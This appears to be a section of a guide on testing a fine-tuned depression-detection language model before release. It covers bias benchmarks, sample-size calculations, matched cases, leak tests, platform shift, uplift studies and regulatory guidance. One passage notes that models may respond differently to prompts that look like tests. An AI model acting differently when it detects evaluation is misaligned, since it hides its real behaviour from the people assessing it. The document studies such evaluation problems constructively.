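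But a method that reduces bias in one model can fail in another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained adapters to correct bias in two models, targeting the five personas for which each model was most biased. Bias fell by 16.8% in Bielik-11B and rose by 13.9% in Qwen3-4B. The rise was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the correction did not work on Qwen.

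### What bias benchmarks can miss

BBQ tests whether a model chooses stereotyped answers to short multiple-choice questions, not whether it understands a dialect, treats two patients alike or detects depression equally well in men and women. The hypothetical classifier answers only yes or no, so BBQ could not test it properly. BBQ could test its base model, but a good score would give no information about the labels the group later used.

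Even for chat models, a low score on a test for sexism or racism may not mean that the model will treat people fairly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the results, and the scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the models' behaviour in other tasks.

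Part of the problem may be that models respond differently to prompts that look like tests. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found early evidence of this for gender bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) adds that many benchmarks do not resemble real conversations and make it hard to tell whether a model is biased or merely knows that a stereotype exists. Models need that knowledge to explain why a sentence is racist.

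Benchmarks are still useful for noticing that something has changed. If the BBQ score of the invented group's base model falls 30 points after fine-tuning on conversations, the group has good reason to investigate. But to find out whether its depression model is biased, the group needs posts like those the model will process, from writers whose condition and demographic group are known.

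## What a test before deployment should include

An adequate test measures the harms that matter for the model's intended use. It includes people like those the model will affect, and enough of them for a serious fault to show up. A clinic and an employer would therefore need different tests of the same model.

### Uses, harms and thresholds

The invented group should begin by writing down what its depression model is for. Suppose it intends the model only for a clinic that runs it on posts adult patients have agreed to share, where a clinician reads every flagged post before contacting anyone. The group excludes screening job applicants or pupils, running the model on people who have not consented, and using it as a chatbot. It should still test the excluded uses a little, because some people will ignore the exclusions.

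Riskier uses need stronger evidence. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the clinic, a clinician checks every flag, but nobody checks the posts that the model leaves unflagged, so missing a patient is more dangerous than flagging one wrongly.

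The group also has to define "depressed". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI testing, advises testers to define precisely what they will measure before they start. Diagnoses from medical records are cheap but may reflect clinicians' biases. An interview by a clinician who has not seen the model's answer is better but much more expensive.

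Patients and clinicians should help choose which groups to compare and which harms to count. Patients may worry more about a flag that stays in their records than about an awkward phone call. At an advisory meeting summarised in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), two speakers from MIT wanted patients and clinicians to help design safety benchmarks and to test models on simulated crises.

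Finally, the team sets its thresholds before anyone sees a result. It might require the model to miss at most 25% of depressed people in every group, wrongly flag at most 12% of people without depression, and show a gap of less than 10 percentage points between groups. These figures are invented, and real ones should come from clinicians and patients. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to specify success and failure criteria in advance and to hide the test data from the model's developers, who might otherwise adjust the model to fit it.

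### Comparison with the base model

The group should also run every test on the base model, with written instructions in place of fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model does no better, releasing it has no benefit that could justify the risks. The comparison also shows which faults fine-tuning introduced.

Ordinary test cases can hide a model's faults. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 clinical cases, with six kinds of variation in how the cases were told. All the models did well on the unaltered cases, but medical fine-tuning made models less consistent, less fair and worse at extracting information.

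A specialised model can also be worse than a general one at the most important part of its job. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) found that mental health models such as SoulChat2 consistently did worse than general models such as GPT-4o-mini at recognising a crisis, judging its severity and deciding when to escalate it. Testing a fine-tuned model against its own base model isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which this comparison does not do because the models had different origins.

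### How many people the test needs

Suppose the invented model misses 20% of depressed women and 30% of depressed men. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to calculate the number of people needed to detect such a gap. At the usual 5% significance level, and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists), the number in each group is

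*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

A common variant of the formula gives 293 men and 293 women. All of them must be depressed, because the model can only miss depression in people who have it. If the testers recruit at random from a population in which 5% are depressed, they need 293 / 0.05 = 5,860 men and as many women, and have to find out which of them are depressed.

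With only 100 depressed people in each group, the test would miss this gap more often than not, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be nearly worthless. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers who audit their own models may prefer to reverse the test and treat the model as unfair until the data show otherwise. If the model actually misses 20% of depressed people in both groups, they would need about 250 in each to show that the gap is under 10 points.

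Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. Its simulations gave only 73% power at that size, so 80% power probably takes closer to 10,000. All 78 subgroups in its benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients. The median was 308, and the smallest subgroup, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

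The hypothetical group can avoid most of the recruitment work by finding depressed people through clinics that have already diagnosed them. But clinic patients are probably more seriously ill than other depressed people, and so easier to detect. The sample will also have a far higher proportion of depressed people than the population does, so the group has to recalculate the share of flags that are correct, using the population's rate of depression.

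Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the group should name its two or three most important comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

Some groups will always be small, such as older speakers of a minority dialect. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its method gives reliable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25. Such methods draw on data from related groups, so they may miss a fault that affects only the small group.

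Equal error rates can mislead too, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns. If doctors diagnose depression in men only when it is severe, the men labelled depressed in the test data will be easy cases, and the model could appear equally good for both sexes while missing many men with milder depression.

### Matched cases

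Tests that change only the group stated in a post or profile need no diagnoses, because the right answer should be the same for both versions.

Tests that change one detail of a profile also need fewer posts than tests that compare separate sets of people. Suppose the testers add a line to each profile that mentions either a mosque or a church. If the model flags only the mosque version for 5% of posts and only the church version for 1%, about 290 posts are enough to detect the 4-point gap with 80% power. Detecting the same gap between two separate sets of people, flagged at rates of 16% and 12%, would take nearly 1,200 people in each set. A dialect is harder to swap than a line in a profile, so the group should pay native speakers of the dialect to rewrite posts.

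Testers should count refusals as well as changed answers, because discarding refusals as invalid can hide the main result. *HALF* (2025) added demographic details to the prompts for two mental health tasks. Scores for several large commercial models moved by only a few points, but on one task a Llama model with 3 billion weights refused more than 6,200 times and one with 8 billion refused more than 9,900 times.

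### Refusals, leaks and unfamiliar text

Someone may use the model as a chatbot despite the exclusion, so the group should send it harmful requests, harmless ones and messages from people in distress. People should read the replies. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that automatic judges could reliably rate a conversation's guidance but not yet its safety. NAAIMES advises checking any automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

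To look for memorised records, the group can give the model the opening words of training posts and see whether it continues them correctly. It can also plant a few posts with made-up phone numbers in the training data. If one of those numbers appears in the output, the model has certainly memorised it.

A test in which 300 attempts produce no leak still allows a true rate of about one leak in 100 attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce about 1,000 leaks. The 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

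The rule assumes independent trials. If the 300 attempts are thirty rewordings of each of ten prompts, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt, the group effectively has ten trials and an upper limit of 26%.

The group also needs to test the model on recipes, song lyrics, other languages and posts from other platforms. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained models on 35,556 posts to recognise depression, anxiety and stress, then tested them on new posts from the same collection and on posts from two other sources. The table gives the range for three models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

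| Source of test posts | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.983–0.987 | 0.056–0.060 |
| Reddit | 0.637–0.685 | 0.208–0.229 |
| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | 0.506–0.542 |

Part of this drop comes from the labels. The Reddit and Twitter posts were labelled for emotions, and Pall and Yadav counted a sad or disappointed comment as a sign of depression. Those posts were also much shorter than the training posts. The loss from changing platform alone may therefore be smaller, but is unlikely to be zero.

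Further training on a modest amount of local data (625 Reddit posts or 286 tweets) raised AUC by an average of 0.216. Rescaling the models' confidence removed 88% of the calibration error but made them no better at telling the categories apart.

### Help with targeting

The group could run what NAAIMES calls a human uplift study to measure how much the model helps someone who wants to single people out. Such a study compares what people can do with an AI system to what they can do by ordinary means, such as a web search.

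The group would need volunteers who agree to a clinical interview and let testers examine their posts. It would then ask the testers to pick out the depressed volunteers. A third of the testers would use only a search engine, a third the base model and a third the fine-tuned model. The group would record correct picks, wrong picks and time spent. The difference in results between testers using the base model and those using the fine-tuned one is the best estimate of the marginal risk, though it cannot show how many more employers would start screening because the tool had improved.

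### Repeating the tests

The group should fine-tune the model with at least five random seeds, test each version and report the range of scores instead of the best one. It should also vary the wording of the instructions it gives the base model. Results from repeated runs on the same post are not independent, so the analysis has to separate differences between posts from differences between runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method for this kind of data and illustrates it with 22 leading models on three benchmarks.

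Consistency alone does not show that a model works. Shen and colleagues found that compressed models rarely changed their answers when a case was reworded, even though their performance had collapsed. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper computers, and anyone who does so has to repeat the tests.

### Who runs which test

| Test | Releasing group | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
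| Error rates by group | On recruited volunteers | On its own patients |
| Matched cases | Before release | Again, if its patient profiles look different |
| Memorised records | Before release | Cannot do this without the training posts |
| Help with targeting | Before release | Checks which staff can run the model, and on whom |
| Unfamiliar text | Other platforms and languages | The kinds of message its patients write |
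| Clinicians working with the model | Can only simulate this | Before relying on the flags |
| Changes over time | Collects reports and warns users | Repeats the main tests regularly |

Only the clinic can find out how common depression is among its patients, and therefore how often a flag is correct, and see what its staff do with the flags. If most flags are false, as in the earlier example, clinicians might start to ignore them all. They might also be less careful with patients the model had not flagged.

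The FDA's draft guidance distinguishes the performance of a model alone from that of a person and the model together. The clinic could measure both. It could first run the model for three months without showing its flags to the treating staff, while a clinician outside the team checks flagged posts for immediate danger. It could then show staff the flags and check whether the staff identify more depressed patients than before. The draft also suggests that at least three sites in different regions may be appropriate, so success at one clinic would not justify claiming that the model works in clinics generally.

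It is less clear who is responsible for failures than who should run which tests. At the FDA's advisory meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot, said developers should be mostly responsible when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, pointed out that deployers usually carry the legal liability. The invented group and the clinic should agree in writing who runs each test, who can stop the use of the model, and how the clinic reports errors.

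### From results to a release decision

The group should also decide in advance what each result would lead it to do.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model meets every threshold, beats the base model, leaks nothing in 3,000 attempts and helps little with targeting | Give the weights to approved researchers and clinics |
| It works well for clinics but leaks training text or helps considerably with targeting | Offer hosted access only, with identity checks and a limit on requests |
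| The test is too small to settle whether a serious gap exists | Offer hosted access for research, with no clinical use |
| It does no better than the base model, or fails a group badly even after retraining | Do not release it |

Hosting the model deals with leaks because the service can return only a yes or a no, but it does little to stop someone from checking one person. If the model fails for only one group, the researchers could exclude that group from the intended use, but its members would then get no benefit from the model.

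Whatever it decides, the group should publish the thresholds and when it set them, the version tested, the results and sample size for each group, the failures, and the tests it did not run. Much of this can go in the safety card described earlier. A negative result is worth publishing too, because another laboratory may be about to build the same model. The test posts should stay private to protect the people who wrote them and keep the posts out of later models' training data.

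### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass its test and still be unsafe to deploy, because the test may have missed the harm, left out some of the people affected, given an unstable result or differed from real use.

The hypothetical group's test counts missed cases of depression, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm, which is that people go without help. A clinic with a nine-month waiting list could find every depressed patient and still help very few. When the FDA's advisers discussed a therapy chatbot, they wanted evidence beyond a standard symptom questionnaire, including how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses safety events.

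A representative test sample is hard to get because people who volunteer their posts and sit through an interview differ from those who refuse. People who distrust doctors or write only under a pseudonym will rarely take part. Weighting the results by age or sex cannot fully correct for this if the missing people also write differently about their distress.

A model that scores consistently in testing may do worse when conditions change. When Pall and Yadav trained each model five times with different random seeds, AUC on the original collection varied by 0.001 or less, yet every model did much worse on the other platforms. Repeating the training shows how much the score depends on chance, but not what will happen when slang changes or a clinic starts treating younger patients. According to the FDA's draft, testing before release may not fully control such risks.

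Laboratory tests can also rank risks differently from ordinary use. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) tested three chatbots using fixed prompts, red teaming (people trying to make the chatbots break their rules), and people doing everyday tasks with them. It scored the risk of invalid or unreliable output from 0 to 10.

| Chatbot | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
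| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts gave the lowest risk score for two of the chatbots and the highest for the third. The pilot was small, and the three kinds of test used partly different measures, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a developer who had used only fixed prompts could not have known whether the score was too high or too low.

A pass therefore means only that this version, used in this way on people like these, showed no fault large enough for the test to detect. That can be a good reason to start a supervised trial in a clinic, but not to let the model run unsupervised or to use it in a school.

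### Whether small groups can afford it

One objection to such a test is the expense. At an invented price of $100 per clinical interview, diagnosing 11,720 randomly recruited people would cost about $1.2 million, for a model that cost $66 to train. Small companies complained to the FDA's advisers about the financial burden of regulation. If every fine-tuned model needed such a test, only large companies might publish them, and speakers of minority languages could lose models that only small developers would build.

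Most of the plan is much cheaper than this. Matched cases, leak tests and tests on unfamiliar text need a few thousand prompts and some staff time. Recruiting 293 people with known depression in each of two groups would reduce that part of the interview bill to about $59,000, though measuring false flags would also require people without depression. In its draft, the FDA does not expect a statistically powered test for every subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

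Several laboratories could also share one set of labelled posts, held by an institution that runs the tests for them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, but it will focus first on models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme therefore does not yet help a group with a text classifier.

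A group that still cannot afford the full test can claim less for its model. It can publish its paper, code and pilot results, offer hosted access for research, and leave clinical use to someone with the money to test it. Cost is a good reason not to demand the whole plan for every upload to Hugging Face, but a poor reason to let a clinic rely on an untested model, because the harm to a patient the model misses doesn't depend on what the model cost to train. For minority languages, public funding for shared tests would be better than lower standards.

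### How the plan compares with official guidance

General guidance covers the measurement steps best. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft from January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. NAAIMES builds on that draft but leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so a group that followed it exactly would not learn how much its model helps people target individuals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) include a draft on deliberate misuse, but that draft is for developers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models.

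NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to the plan described here. It sets out a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's aims. It too is a draft, and the comment period ended in October.

The FDA's device guidance is the most demanding on thresholds, subgroups and clinical sites. The agency issued it as a draft in January 2025 and later put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health, so a developer of such a device has no authorised example to copy.

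The European Union's AI Act will make some of this testing compulsory. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. These duties fall mainly on whoever puts the finished system on the market, which may be a software company rather than the researchers who published the weights.

The EU amendment that postponed these duties for recruitment tools also postponed them for other high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. A depression tool that counts as a medical device could fall under the later date, though medical device law already applies to it.

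The same amendment may make testing by group easier. To compare error rates, testers need sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which the GDPR restricts. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the amendment extends the legal basis for some processing meant to detect bias. Testers would still have to check whether their own use of the data qualifies.
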